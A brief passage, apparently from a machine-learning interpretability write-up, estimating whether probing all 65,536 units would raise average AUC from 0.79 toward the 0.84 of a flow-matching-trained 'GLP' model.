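Probing all 65,536 units would take little compute, since it requires no new activation model. The earlier calculation for larger pools suggests that the average AUC would rise from 0.79 to about 0.82 just from having more units to choose from. If it reached the GLP's 0.84, little of the GLP's advantage on that model could be attributed to the flow-matching objective.
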